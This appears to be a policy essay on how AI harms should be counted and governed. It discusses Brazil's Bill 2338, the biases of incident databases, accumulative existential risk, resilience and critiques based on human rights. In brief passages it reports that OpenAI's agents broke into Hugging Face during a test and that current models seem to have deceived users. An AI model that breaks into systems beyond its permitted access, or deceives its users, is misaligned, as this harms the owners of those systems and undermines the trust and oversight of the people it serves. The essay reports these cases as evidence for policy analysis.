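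The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, but it did not take place. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

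On 21 August 2026, Brazil's AI bill was still waiting for the committee's report and had no date for a vote, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In *Brazil’s AI Act*, the law firm Barbieri Advogados expected that missing the pre-election window would delay the bill until 2027. If the deputies amend the bill significantly, the Senate must vote on it again.

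Other rules have begun to fill the gap. In June, a committee of the Chamber approved a separate bill on AI and consumers, which includes a right to human review and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Since 26 August, Brazil's medical council has forbidden AI systems to give diagnoses directly to patients. But without Bill 2338, a Brazilian whose benefits stop because of a software error has to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection. Framing Bill 2338 around rights did not prevent the kind of delay that affected the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

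### Counting incidents

Public records of incidents would replace "AI may cause harm" with dates, places and numbers of victims. The OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards serve this purpose. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI risk management should aim to prevent "realized negative impacts", and testing a model is not enough because the people and organisations that use a system also help to cause the harm. Under this framing, the duties are to report harms, investigate them and publish the results.

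The existing figures are useful mainly as evidence that certain harms occur. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy draws on a repository of more than 1,500 entries. In another collection, the AI Harm Library, Data Privacy Brasil found that 29.6% of documented harms directly affected people's psychological and social well-being. That share may not hold for all AI harms, because a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is more likely to make the news than a wrongly refused loan.

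Other biases depend on who reports. Databases that rely on published sources will miss more harms in countries with few journalists, or in languages their editors cannot read. A hospital in northern Ethiopia might give a patient the wrong treatment because of a bad translation into Tigrinya without anyone recording it in a database. Companies control much of the remaining evidence. A count of June 2026 incidents made that summer would have missed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI did not report until September.

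The number of reported incidents can also rise while harm falls. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harmful events in one year and people report 1% of them, making 100 database entries. The next year it causes only 8,000, but a new reporting law raises the share to 2%, making 160 entries. Annual entries have risen by 60% although harmful events have fallen by 20%. A minister who promised to reduce the number of reported incidents would have a reason to oppose the law.

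The unit of counting can mislead readers as much as the total. A database could count all the sexualised images that Grok produced as one entry, the same as one wrongful arrest. It might also count the 2,000 stopped payments as one entry, or omit them if no claimant spoke to a journalist. If only one in 20 claimants complained, the office would have 100 complaints and might think its system worked well.

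The office would learn much more from random checks. If officials carefully reviewed 1,000 of the 100,000 claims, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 20 wrongly stopped payments. The margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000)), so they could estimate that between 1,100 and 2,900 people had lost money. The range is wide, but it does not depend on who complains. It would therefore be valuable to require the office to check a random sample as well as record complaints.

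Even from a complete count, officials could not tell which harms to tackle first or who should remedy them, so ICAAD wants databases to connect each harm to a right.

### Small harms that add up

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns about AI differed from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies bias, because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes this separation. In the usual story, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system destroys humanity or permanently cripples it in one abrupt event. In the "accumulative" story, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

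Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how this might happen. An AI error or attack first disrupts one part of society, such as a financial market. The damage spreads to other parts that depend on it, and some of the effects reinforce each other. For example, governments that watch their citizens more closely may provoke resistance, which they answer with more surveillance. Beyond some threshold, a small additional shock is enough to cause a sudden change.

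Several modest harms could together make a disaster much more likely. Suppose a country has three independent safeguards against a long blackout, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. If hacking, disinformation and lost trust raise each safeguard's chance of failure to 10%, the chance that all three fail becomes a thousand times higher, or one in a thousand, even though none of the three changes looks existential on its own.

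Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario illustrates well how a weakened society might fail to recover. But these harms are large, and a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a catastrophe for any society, so the scenario does not show that present harms, such as biased hiring, could lead to collapse if they merely continued.

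She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody can predict such complicated effects, and answers that complexity is a reason for better monitoring and for simulations. That is fair, but she leaves open where the thresholds lie, so a regulator cannot yet tell how close society is to one.

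Her proposal would use more than one policy to address present and future harms. She wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for harms that accumulate, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For the most advanced AI, she also wants central oversight, with international monitoring similar to nuclear controls. Incident reports would help address both present and future harms, while many rules on hiring or lending would address only present ones.

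A regulator following this approach would ask whether the welfare office's errors were part of a wider problem. If 30 similar offices used the same software, about 60,000 people would have lost payments. Some might stop trusting the authorities and ignore official warnings in an emergency. The regulator would then have grounds to act against the supplier rather than leave each office to correct its own mistakes.

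If an AI system's errors had no wider effects, the accumulative view would give the regulator no particular reason to correct them. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. A claimant who cannot pay her rent because of such an error deserves help whether or not her case adds to existential risk, so this framing needs a separate commitment to rights.

### Resilience

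In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that governments should rely less on making models safe and more on preparing society for AI. They favour many kinds of defence, but consider resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover from it, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty model or something nobody foresaw.

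Kapoor and colleagues think that AI will transform society, but that the speed of the change will depend mainly on people and organisations. In their view, many AI executives ignore these bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing down AI. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how.

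*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to utopian and dystopian predictions that treat AI as something like a separate species. The essay also applies the word "normal" to electricity and the internet, so it does not mean that AI is unimportant.

Unlike most alternatives to the word "potential", this framing also changes how people talk about benefits. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs also have to pass clinical trials, which take years. A careful official would therefore write that AI could bring cures sooner if trials also became faster, and would then try to speed them up. Kapoor and colleagues also consider the harm caused by delay, and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human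 drivers.

Most of the duties would fall on public institutions rather than developers. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes finding their weaknesses with indicators of a country's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI. There is some demand for such work. In a 2026 survey by Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, most respondents favoured a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure". Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that people discuss how to build and align AI in far more detail than how to prepare society for it.

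A resilient welfare office would keep paying flagged claimants until an official had checked their cases. Suppose its software flags 5,000 people who each receive $800 a month, and 3,000 of them really are claiming too much. If the checks take a month, the office will pay out $2.4 million that it did not owe, some of which it may recover, but the other 2,000 people will not go a month without their benefits. Continuing payments during the checks would protect claimants from careless officials and faulty software, even if nobody could explain the errors.

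Neely (2026), a consultant, notes in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that organisations that move fast may also break controls they later wish they had kept, but replies that waiting is not neutral because AI tools will arrive anyway. Another critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if this is true, it is not an argument against the essay's claims.

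A more serious problem is that the bottlenecks that make organisations slow to adapt will also make them slow to build defences. A hospital may need two years to replace its computer systems, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues do not assume that AI will improve slowly, and they plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research. The faster AI improves, the more time a society needs to prepare, and delaying the release of dangerous models is one way to gain that time. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so resilience is better as an addition to rules for developers than as a replacement. Replacing those rules would also leave taxpayers with costs that a careless supplier should pay.

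### Risks as affected people describe them

Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates, argues that the debate about AI risk neglects the people AI will affect most, such as migrants, disabled people, children and poor people. It calls for these groups to help decide what counts as a risk and to be able to refuse some uses of AI altogether. People would then ask whether to use AI at all before asking how to use it safely.

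The essay calls its approach "neo-Luddite", after a 1990 manifesto by Chellis Glendinning, who admired the Luddites for challenging those who concentrated wealth and power in the name of progress. The essay asks, for example, how people's lives might improve if governments spent the money for automated policing on justice and reparations instead. Official documents on AI seldom ask about such alternatives. The question needs figures to be useful, though, and the essay gives none.

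They propose more conventional duties than the label suggests. They see no need for new rights, and want governments to apply existing human rights treaties to AI. Developers and users of AI would have to assess its effects on rights from the design stage onwards, be open about their systems and provide remedies. They would also have to involve affected groups throughout, and ensure those groups have enough money and information to take part properly. The UN's Advisory Body had also proposed sorting risks by who is vulnerable, but experts drew up its list.

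*AI and Digital Technologies*, from New Zealand's Te Kāhui Tika Tangata Human Rights Commission, recommends treating AI as infrastructure that needs long-term planning and public accountability, rather than as a set of products. It also recommends basing governance on human rights and on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. Such a treaty can give a people a stronger claim than an invitation to comment, because officials can ignore comments.

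If the welfare office consulted claimants before buying the software, it might learn about harms that an error rate doesn't measure. Someone who loses a payment just before the rent is due can lose their home, and a person without internet access can't appeal online. In the worst-affected neighbourhoods, where the system wrongly flags about one person in nine, residents might also notice the pattern before any auditor did. They could then ask the office to hire more staff instead of using the software.

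Refusing a system can also hurt people. If human checkers make more mistakes than the software, keeping them will leave more people without their money. Those people would also be affected, but nobody could identify them in advance to invite them to a meeting. The claimants who do attend may have more time or confidence than the rest, and may disagree with each other. Consultation works better if the office brings its error rates to the meeting, so people can compare the software with what they have now.

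The essay is weakest on catastrophic risks. It calls the concept of AI safety a distraction from the unequal effects of AI, but gives no evidence that concern about one has reduced concern about the other. Dismissing the subject may also reduce campaigners' influence. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. This is too sweeping, since unions and progressive groups have campaigned for several AI laws. But if advanced AI changes the economy as much as its developers expect, people with low incomes will need advocates who have already thought about it.

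### Harms without a precedent

Policies based on documented harm can miss a harm that has never happened. Brazil's Bill 2338, for example, would not apply to the research, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market, as long as developers respect laws on consumers, the environment and personal data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the bill's duties might not cover a similar breach in Brazil. The exemption seems sensible for a prototype that cannot affect anyone outside the laboratory, and senators approved it in 2024, when no such breach was on record.

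A record without catastrophes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the usual 5% standard, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, because a 26% annual risk still leaves about a 5% chance of ten such years (0.74^10). Even a 1% annual risk would be intolerable if the catastrophe were human extinction. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI models change every few months.

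One answer is to count near misses and laboratory tests as evidence and include them in incident databases, because they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, as the agent breaches did. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who warns that advanced AI could be dangerous, points to cases in which current models seem to have deceived their users. These cases give researchers something to measure, though they do not prove that a future model will deceive people on a scale that matters.

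Rules based on human rights can also require prevention, as the UN Guiding Principles do, even though people associate such rules with victims and courts. Brazil's Bill 2338 would ban autonomous weapons without waiting for a record of victims there, and would let regulators add new uses to the high-risk list. These measures help only if somebody has thought of the danger, so a regulator would need staff whose job is to imagine what could go wrong.

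Kasirzadeh's work suggests that some unprecedented disasters would have familiar parts. No cyberattack has cut off power on three continents, but engineers know how blackouts spread and can strengthen the grid. Resilience requires even less foresight, because a hospital's generator works whether a storm or an AI system caused the blackout.

None of these answers is enough for a catastrophe that gives no warning and leaves nobody to recover. Governments would have to act on a forecast, and they can reasonably ask forecasters to explain their reasoning and say in advance which test results would change their minds. Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 10% should be able to say what a laboratory could observe next year that would lower their estimate to 5%, and someone who puts it at zero should be able to say what would raise it.
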